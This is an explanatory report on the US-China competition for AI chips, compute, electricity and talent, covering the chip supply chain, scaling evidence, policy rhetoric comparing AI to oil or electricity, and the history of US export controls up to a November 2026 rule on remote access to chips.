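# The race for AI chips, computing power and talent, and what it means for slowing AI down

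## What do chips, compute and talent have to do with AI progress?

Companies and governments, above all in the United States and China, are competing for the compute and talent needed to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Compute means specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Talent means chiefly the researchers who work out how to get more from the same machines. Developers with more of both have generally built more capable models, so this competition helps determine who leads in AI. It also affects how cautiously anyone can develop the technology.

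### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor that performs a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once. An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and using the model means multiplying and adding those numbers in large blocks. The blocks split easily into independent pieces, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor, which is better suited to varied tasks done in sequence. Nvidia's H100 has become the usual standard of comparison, and analysts often give the power of other chips in "H100-equivalents". The H100 came out in 2022 at about $34,000, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

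Training is the process that sets the parameters. A language model starts out with random numbers and produces a prediction of the next fragment of some text (a token). Software then adjusts every parameter slightly, in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic involved is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

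so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single H100, at its peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need some 190 years. Ten thousand of them would need a week, or in practice several weeks, since no cluster runs at its peak.

Running a model, which engineers call inference, uses its parameters to produce answers one token at a time, without changing them. Each answer takes little compute, but a popular service produces them around the clock for hundreds of millions of people. The speed at which a chip can move data through its memory often limits inference, as the Washington think tank CNAS explains in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). Labs also need compute for experiments, which show them which training methods work before they commit to a large run. Experiments take up most of the labs'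 compute spending, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A shortage of chips therefore reduces a lab's research as well as its sales.

### The supply chain

The first step in making a chip is designing it, which takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Nvidia, in California, dominates this step. Its chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design most of the rest, and Huawei is the main designer in China. Most of these companies don't own a chip factory.

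Only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to print the most advanced chip designs onto silicon. The machine projects a pattern of ultraviolet light onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Chemicals then etch the pattern into the material underneath, and the factory repeats the cycle for each layer, through hundreds of steps.

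For a leading chip, that factory almost always belongs to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC is expanding in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its plants are in Taiwan, and CNAS estimates that a new plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes more. US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, so its Ascend chips come instead from SMIC, a manufacturer in Shanghai. SMIC has to use an older generation of lithography because export controls also keep EUV machines out of China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's production of AI compute in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

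Fabrication produces the logic, the part of the chip that calculates. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it from being idle. Three companies make nearly all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. By the end of 2025, it accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC joins the memory and logic in a single package roughly eight weeks before the chip ships.

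Server assembly is the least exclusive stage. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of it, and Dell and Supermicro sell finished servers from the United States, so buyers have a choice of supplier that they lack at earlier stages. The servers go into a data centre, where thousands of chips work as one machine. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas, for example, will cost $32 billion and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

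The last link in the chain is electricity. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven running constantly. The International Energy Agency, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, expects the electricity use of data centres of all kinds to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, around 3% of world demand. Many companies generate power, but few build the equipment. Three firms (GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan) make most of the world's large gas turbines, and orders for turbines rose 70% in 2025. Electricity is the only link where China has the clear advantage. China generates almost twice as much electricity as the United States and uses 0.8% of it for data centres, against 6% in the US, according to Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report*.

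The main bottleneck has changed almost every year. In chip production, it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory, which Epoch AI expects to remain in short supply through 2027. For the build-out as a whole, CNAS judges that electricity was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025 and that chip production overtook it in 2026. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, still ranks power among the main constraints in the United States, because grid connections there can take years. Both views can be right, because a company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

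### Why more compute gives more capable models

A model with more parameters can capture more patterns, and more training text gives it more patterns to capture. Increasing either requires more compute. No one has a complete theory of why the results improve so steadily, but they have done so for over a decade.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much training compute contributes to performance across 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They used MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the most capable models of their time, they attribute 80–90% of the differences in performance to training compute. But the returns diminish. They estimate that ten times the compute multiplies a model's odds of a right answer by about 2.2. A model that gets half the questions right would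 then get 69%, a second tenfold increase would bring it to 83%, and a third to 91%. Part of that flattening occurs because scores can't exceed 100%. The rest occurs because each further 2.2-fold increase in the odds takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Over the study period, the training compute of the top model grew about 5,000-fold.

The data end just as "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were arriving, so these figures may not hold for them. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation. Small models vary widely depending on who built them and how, while chips matter most for the most advanced models.

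### Ideas and talent

Researchers are a separate input to AI progress because they change how much a given amount of compute achieves. A better model design or cleaner training data lets a lab reach the same capability with fewer operations. A lab that finds a method ten times as efficient can get roughly the same results as a rival with ten times as many chips.

It is uncertain how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guesses that it falls around tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Mertens and colleagues estimate a slower pace, 7.5-fold over about two years, but they count only improvements that spread across the whole field and treat each company's private know-how separately.

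The value of new ideas also depends partly on chips. Earlier researchers estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested key innovations from those years in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the remainder seems to come from a few ideas that help more as training runs get larger. The main one is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, it was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor in a tiny run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Those experiments were far smaller than commercial training runs, so the pattern may not hold at that scale. If it does, the developers that already have the most compute benefit most from good ideas.

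Unlike chips, ideas leak, because researchers publish, talk and change employers. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024. According to Epoch AI, several other labs followed within months, in some cases with several times less training compute.

One direct way a leader's progress reaches others is through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download them, adapt them and run them on their own machines. In July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI systems, were all open-weight and Chinese, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

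Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This passes on some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI guesses, on patchy evidence, that distillation cuts the compute a lab needs several-fold. That would be a real help, but probably too little to make up for having a tenth as many chips.

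### The competitors

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI labs (and their models) | OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama), xAI, part of SpaceX (Grok) | DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (GLM), MiniMax, ByteDance (Doubao), Tencent, Baidu (ERNIE), Xiaomi |
| Chip designers | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Huawei |
| Cloud companies and other large owners of data centres | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave | Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Baidu |

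Some AI companies are both rivals and suppliers. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents most of its compute from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Anthropic therefore depends for much of its compute on Google, whose models compete with Claude.

The US government supports its companies by restricting what China can buy, while the Chinese government supports its own by backing domestic substitutes. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands matter because of the firms based there. Other countries are trying to join the race through investment. France announced a €109 billion plan for AI infrastructure in February 2025, and the Emirati company G42 wants to bring the United Arab Emirates' data centre capacity to 5 gigawatts, as McGeady and Riess describe in *Great Power Competition*.

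The size of the US lead in computing power depends on what is counted. The International Data Center Authority's 2026 report, as summarised by Computer Weekly, puts the worldwide capacity of data centres of all kinds at 67.7 gigawatts. The United States has 43% of it, China about 13%, Germany 8%, the United Kingdom 3% and Japan 2.5%. The Chinese figure is the least certain, since McGeady and Riess earlier put it at 25%. Much of this capacity also serves ordinary websites and business software. For AI chips alone, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI put China's share by ownership lower, at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but that estimate excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

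### The problem with slowing down

A lab that runs short of compute can turn customers away, raise its prices, cut research or train smaller models. CNAS points out that each of these means less revenue, slower progress and a weaker position against competitors. A lab that slows down on purpose to give safety work time to catch up takes on much the same losses.

Suppose the leading lab is four months ahead and holds back its next model for six months to test it for dangerous behaviour. If the second-place lab keeps going, it ends up two months ahead, and an equally powerful model arrives anyway, from a developer that took less care. Each lab knows that a competitor may overtake it if it slows down, and governments can reason the same way about other countries. McGeady and Riess observe that both firms and governments see potentially existential stakes in winning or losing.

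## Why do governments and companies compare AI to oil or electricity, and does the comparison hold?

Leaders often compare AI to oil or electricity, and the two comparisons lead to different policies. Oil is scarce, a few countries control much of the supply, and a country at war can cripple its enemy by cutting off its oil. If AI is like oil, a government should secure as much of it as possible and deny it to rivals. Electricity is an input to nearly everything, and its value comes from how widely people use it. If AI is like electricity, who builds the best AI matters less than whose factories, hospitals and offices make the most of it.

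### Who makes the comparison, and why

Both ideas appear in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy. On export controls, the administration writes of "denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource", meaning advanced compute. On infrastructure, it groups AI with past general-purpose technologies, and it says slow adoption by large organisations holds back AI's benefits more than a lack of good models does. It also wants buyers to trade compute on spot and forward markets, like other commodities, so that start-ups and academics needn't sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies. The administration reconciles the two ideas by proposing to withhold chips from adversaries and sell allies everything from hardware to applications.

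Senior officials have since talked mostly about winning and about keeping the technology from other countries. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, President Trump said the United States was ahead and "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Five days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the relationship with China on AI, had said there was "no day after tomorrow if China wins", according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. Bessent also told a House committee that keeping advanced chips from other countries was "very important", according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

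European and Chinese planners put more weight on using AI. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) calls AI a "fundamental production factor", and its main concern is that only 13.5% of EU businesses use it. The Commission is putting about €1 billion into raising that share, in fields from robotics to cancer screening. But it also calls the most advanced models a "strategic asset" and wants Europe to have its own. China's State Council, in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, aims for over 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

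Companies tend to choose the comparison that suits what they sell. In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls AI "essential infrastructure, like electricity and the internet". He predicts that every nation will build it and expects the world to spend trillions of dollars more on it. Nvidia would receive a good part of that money. Its "sovereign AI" business, which supplies countries that want their own AI systems, more than tripled in a year to over $30 billion, according to Lokmat Times.

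OpenAI, which needs power for its data centres, treats electricity itself as the scarce resource in *Seizing the AI opportunity*, writing that "Electrons are the new oil". It points out that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. It asked the US government to aim for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year and to create a strategic reserve of the raw materials that AI infrastructure needs (Latitude Media, *OpenAI pushes the White House to invest in the grid*). The gap in usable power is smaller than the gap in capacity, because China's grid can't always carry what its new wind and solar farms generate. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), a RAND working paper, adds that China's supply has also been less reliable.

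The comparison changes when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talks about the product rather than the inputs. He told an infrastructure conference in March 2026 that intelligence would be "a utility, like electricity or water", which people buy from OpenAI "on a meter", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. Part of that comparison is inconvenient for OpenAI, because governments usually regulate what electricity and water suppliers charge and require them to serve everyone in their area.

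### How far compute resembles oil

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *Compute is a Strategic Resource* that compute, like oil, is highly useful to economies and armies, concentrated in a few countries, controllable and scarce.

AI companies' budgets support the claim that compute is useful. OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, according to a figure IAPS cites from the news site The Information. Its military value is harder to establish. Any army can use oil as fuel, but compute helps an army only after someone has trained a good model and built it into a working drone, cyber operation or planning system.

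Some critics doubt that more compute is an advantage. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued in 2025 that scarcity had pushed Chinese companies to invent very efficient training methods, and that China would be even stronger once it could also make its own advanced chips. IAPS replies that if scarcity helped, countries would tax imported AI chips and companies would sell theirs, but both are buying as many as they can. It adds that developers who find a more efficient method use the savings to train larger models and serve more customers.

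The reply is an effective argument against the idea that less compute is better overall, but not against Villasenor's narrower point that a country under pressure may learn methods it will keep. According to Fortune figures cited by Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*, Chinese models can now handle about 75% of the engineering tasks tracked by Larridin, a measurement platform, at about a fifth of the cost of American models. American models are still better at the most complex tasks.

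The claim about concentration is the strongest of the four. The United States alone has most of the world's AI compute, while no country today produces much more than a fifth of the world's oil. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated, since it depends on TSMC and ASML. But unlike oil deposits, which are fixed by geology, chip factories are the result of decades of investment and accumulated skill. A determined country can eventually build its own, although China's difficulties without EUV machines suggest that this may take a long time.

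Governments can't control access to AI chips as completely as they could control access to oil. IAPS gives the example of the Second World War, when the Allies had far more oil than Germany, and the United States cut off Japan's supply in 1941. A tank has to carry its fuel, but an AI developer can rent a chip over the internet from a data centre abroad. A ban on shipping chips therefore leaves a gap unless the government also controls who rents them. The White House wants to explore location checks on chips to make sure that they aren't in countries of concern, but these checks wouldn't show who is using the chips.

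The 1941 oil embargo is also a warning that cutting off a country's supply can provoke it. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after the embargo began, then seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

IAPS observes that demand for the best chips far exceeds supply and that Nvidia's flagship costs three times as much, after inflation, as its flagship of five years earlier. The higher price is weak evidence of scarcity, because the newer chip also does far more. The shortage is real, but it is a shortage of factory capacity, which companies can expand, and not of a finite resource like oil. Older chips have at times been cheap to rent even while buyers queued for new ones. In this respect compute is closer to steel, IAPS's other comparison, because the capacity to keep producing steel was what counted.

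Chips also age. A government can store oil underground for decades, but chips break down, and newer ones soon do the same work with less power. A country therefore has to keep buying chips to keep a lead in compute. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year, a country that held 10% of it and bought nothing more would hold 5% after one year and just over 1% after three.

What the chips produce can't be stored either. Anton Leicht points out in *Datacenter Delusions* that a country can fill a gas reservoir for the winter, but it can't stockpile AI's answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. A country that relies on a foreign AI service can therefore lose it overnight, while a country that can't import new chips falls behind gradually, because the ones it already has keep working.

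### Can a country become an "AI oil state"?

If compute were fully like oil, countries could grow rich and influential by hosting it. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, discussed this idea in 2025, after the US government announced a deal for the Emirati company G42 to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips. An "AI oil state" could rent out compute, hold some back to raise world prices, sell to desperate latecomers, or threaten to change sides in a crisis between the United States and China.

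Leicht argues that most of the countries now building data centres will get none of this. A major oil power in the 2010s produced around 5% of the world's oil. Leicht estimated that the Emirati projects might reach 5–10% of the world's compute if everything went well, while the European Union's planned "gigafactories" and France's projects together would reach perhaps 2%. Most other countries were planning between 100,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, too few to affect world prices. They would also be competing with American cloud companies, which have lower costs, to rent out small amounts of compute.

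A small national data centre can still be worthwhile if it has a specific purpose. A government may want to process military or medical data at home, run all of the country's everyday AI use, train specialised models on confidential data, or try to build a frontier model. These uses need different chips and different levels of security. Leicht complains that governments order the chips before choosing the purpose. Even a country that runs all its AI at home has to import new chips, and usually new models, so it remains partly dependent on other countries.

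Hosting data centres pays a country less than drilling for oil because an oil state owns something its customers can't easily get elsewhere. A country that only hosts a data centre supplies land and electricity, while the chip designer, the cloud company and the AI lab may all be foreign, and most of the profits may go abroad.

Leicht makes an exception for the United Arab Emirates and possibly Saudi Arabia. With plenty of energy and little political opposition, their lasting advantage would be the ability to start using chips quickly when other countries have chips they can't plug in. Governments differ enormously in how fast they can build. Kalra and colleagues recount that China completed a 1,287-mile power line in under three years, while a 732-mile line in the western United States took over 15 years to get from proposal to the start of construction. But the power to override the market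 also lets a state build things nobody needs. Kalra and colleagues also describe Neom, the futuristic city that Saudi Arabia has kept funding while scaling back its plans and struggling to attract private investors.

### How far AI resembles electricity

The oil comparison is about compute, which someone has to buy and install. The electricity comparison is mostly about the models that run on that compute, which are easy to copy and useful in almost any line of work.

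Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the most detailed argument for looking at AI this way, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding studied why some countries overtook others during the industrial revolutions, and found that how widely a country spread a general-purpose technology mattered more than whether it invented the key technology or dominated the most advanced industry, which are the usual explanations. A general-purpose technology is one that keeps improving, has uses across the economy and requires other businesses to change how they work.

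In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding argues that this was because American companies, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, which Ding attributes to computers spreading further through the American economy. On this view, a government that wants national power from AI should train large numbers of competent engineers, help businesses adopt the technology, and worry less about who has the best model this year.

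New technologies take time to spread. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how American factories could use electric power from the 1880s but saw large productivity gains only in the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and left the rest of the factory alone. The gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the work around it. If AI follows that pattern, a six-month delay in releasing a frontier model would make little difference to national power, because most organisations would still be learning to use the previous one.

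A country can also do well at spreading AI without having the best model. According to figures Kumari cites, Chinese open models accounted for 41% of downloads last year on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, more than the American share. Downloads are a rough measure, since many people download a model and never use it, but they suggest that countries may rank differently by use than by capability.

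The main objection to Ding's argument is that AI may not behave like earlier technologies, because it can help to build its own successor. A company couldn't use its generators to invent better ones. If AI speeds up AI research enough, a lead of a few months could grow before the rest of the economy adopted the technology. Military power may also depend less on wide adoption. An agency with a much better system for breaking into computers could do great damage even if no hospital or factory in its country used AI. Ding's cases concern economic power over decades, so they are better evidence about long-run prosperity than about a sudden military advantage.

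### What race talk does in politics

A politician who calls AI the resource that will decide national power can justify measures that would otherwise meet strong resistance. The White House calls its plan a "roadmap to victory" and proposes to exempt data centres from some environmental reviews, ease rules under the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts, open federal land for construction and enforce export controls more strictly. It also wants federal agencies to consider limiting AI funding to states whose AI rules it judges too burdensome. Some of these measures would make sense without a rival, but the race makes them urgent and makes anyone who objects look careless about national security.

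Officials have made the same argument to people who don't want a data centre near their homes. Bloomberg interpreted Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" as partly a message to them, and Trump had warned in August 2026 that the public backlash could give China the upper hand. Officials have also used the argument against calls for caution, with Bessent saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

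The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that companies have encouraged this way of thinking because it benefits them. It says lobbyists have invoked competition with China since the mid-2010s, including to oppose a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. More recently, companies have also used the argument to ask for help. OpenAI, for instance, told the government that letting AI developers train on copyrighted material was a matter of national security. The institute fears that governments will come to see AI companies as too strategically important to let fail.

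These examples are good evidence that companies find the argument useful, but the industry doesn't control which policies governments base on it. Export controls follow from the same reasoning, and they have closed a huge market to Nvidia. The AI Now Institute acknowledges this, and sees Nvidia's promotion of "sovereign AI" as a way to find other customers.

In September 2026, industry and government partly switched sides. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to slow down together, several rivals agreed, and the president invoked China to argue against them. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer ones. Critics now accuse AI companies of self-interest both when they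 resist regulation and when they ask for it. Either accusation may be fair, but whether China would overtake the United States after a US slowdown is a separate question.

### Can talk of a race create one?

Some critics have a more serious worry, that governments may bring about the contest they describe. In *America's AI Action Plan*, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A Chinese official who reads that has reason to expect the worst and to ask for more money and fewer restrictions. American officials can then cite the Chinese response as proof that they were right. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, the Centre for China and Globalisation, has already replied that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit. Gao also suggested that China could use its control of rare earths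 to stop the United States.

*The Race to What?* (Stefan Bauschard, 2026) argues that a large American lead could be dangerous, because China's leaders might act against Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. Bauschard also asks what winning would mean. The White House compares AI to the space race, but that race had a clear goal, which was to land people on the Moon. In AI, a country could lead in frontier models, cyber defence, robotics or the use of AI in factories, and different countries could lead in different areas. Without a clear definition of winning, nobody can say when it would be safe to stop racing.

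One reply is that the rivalry is real whatever people call it. China and the United States had opposing interests over Taiwan, trade and military power in Asia before either government cared about language models, and they still do. Amodei argues that a Chinese lead in AI could allow China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it, but agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues. In September 2026, US security agencies accused several Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, potentially with the Chinese government's knowledge.

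How much the talk matters depends on what each government would do if it trusted the other. Gentler language would change little if both would race regardless. But if each would hold back provided that the other did, a speech that convinces the other side it can't expect restraint does harm, because it removes that side's reason to hold back. The two governments have found room for limited cooperation. In November 2026, Bessent described a dialogue with China in which the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and tell each other about serious incidents, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Neither side committed to slowing down.

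## How do US export controls on AI chips work, and how well do they hold?

Since 2022, the US government has limited who may buy the best AI chips, though it doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI. It does this through export controls, rules that forbid selling a good abroad or require a government licence for the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides who gets a licence.

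BIS can control chips that never enter the United States, because US law extends export controls to many foreign goods made with American technology. TSMC's factories in Taiwan, for example, use American machines and software. A company that ships a controlled chip without the required licence risks fines and criminal charges.

Chinese companies have found ways around each version of the rules. They have bought chips that Nvidia designed to fall just below the limits, obtained banned chips through smugglers and rented chips in other countries. BIS has tightened the rules several times in response, but the White House has allowed sales that earlier rules had stopped.

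### How the rules measure a chip

The rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it does about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 also gives about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length therefore stops a chip's TPP from depending on which bit length its maker uses to quote its speed.

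Since October 2023, a data-centre chip has needed a licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more, about 30% of an H100's. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needs one if its "performance density" is 5.92 or more, according to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*. Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this second test, a designer could split a powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, for the buyer to connect.

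### From the first rules to the AI Diffusion Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered powerful AI chips, supercomputers and the equipment China would need to make advanced chips itself. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections. The H800 had the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them.

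A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. According to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*, BIS dropped the connection speed test, leaving processing power as the main test. BIS also began requiring a licence for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

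Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, half the new limit. It was poor for training but good for inference, because its memory was faster than the H100's. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes. The new controls made it harder for Huawei to build its own chips but didn't stop Nvidia from selling the H20.

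Meanwhile, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to data centres built to serve Chinese customers, and says smuggling probably explains some of it.

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to solve the problem by controlling chip sales worldwide. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, companies in 18 allied countries could buy as many chips as they liked, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal. Every other country had a default allocation equivalent to about 50,000 H100s (790 million TPP), according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is half as many as some companies put in a single data centre. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer didn't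 need a licence.

The rule angered chip companies and many of the countries with a cap, which included India, Israel and Poland. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, which took 18 months to arrive.

In the meantime, companies weren't sure which of the older rules still applied. BIS settled one question on 31 May 2026 by confirming that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Chinese company could apparently still rent chips in someone else's data centre. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power wasn't an export,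 because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology.

### Selling to China again

The Trump administration changed its mind about the H20 twice in 2025. In April, it told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July, the administration said it would grant the licences. In August, it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell in China in return for 15% of the revenue, an arrangement that divided Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

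A much larger change came in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the sales. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its TPP is more than three times the 2023 limit and nearly seven times that of the H20. Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government collects its share as an import duty when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

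The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into practice. Officials had until then refused licences for such chips by default, but now they would judge each application on its merits. Under the rule, shipments to China and Macau of a chip such as the H200 can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The seller also has to show that the order won't take factory capacity from American buyers, and the Chinese customer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

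From December 2025 to May 2026, BIS approved licences for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. The number delivered may be much smaller, because a licence only permits a sale and the Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying.

### The November 2026 rule

The long-awaited replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule deals mainly with renting access to AI chips. The press release, Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November, but the agency's news list gives 16 November, the day the government put the text on public display. The rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already had Chinese customers have a 90-day deadline, which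 Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* wrongly gives as the time before the rule takes effect. As an "interim final" rule, it already binds companies, but BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives a Chinese company "significant" computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule is based on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

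"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H100s (about 15,800 TPP each) or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s (about 36,000 each). A frontier lab trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so the limit is low enough to cover far smaller projects.

Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 500 H100s to a Chinese lab. That comes to 7.9 million TPP, so the data centre doesn't need a licence. If it then rents the lab another 300 at a second site and the two sites share work over a network, BIS counts them together. The total is now 12.7 million TPP, and the data centre needs a licence even though it bought the chips before it had a Chinese customer. It would still need one if it used the chips to train a model for the lab instead of renting them out, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*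 (2026).

A chip supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips for a prohibited purpose, or that this is highly probable, so it has to ask who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them, because BIS sees a high risk that such chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, probably because BIS also restored older licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the Emirates.

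Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which would mainly hurt operators that want to buy more American chips. BIS will decide applications case by case and hasn't published the criteria.

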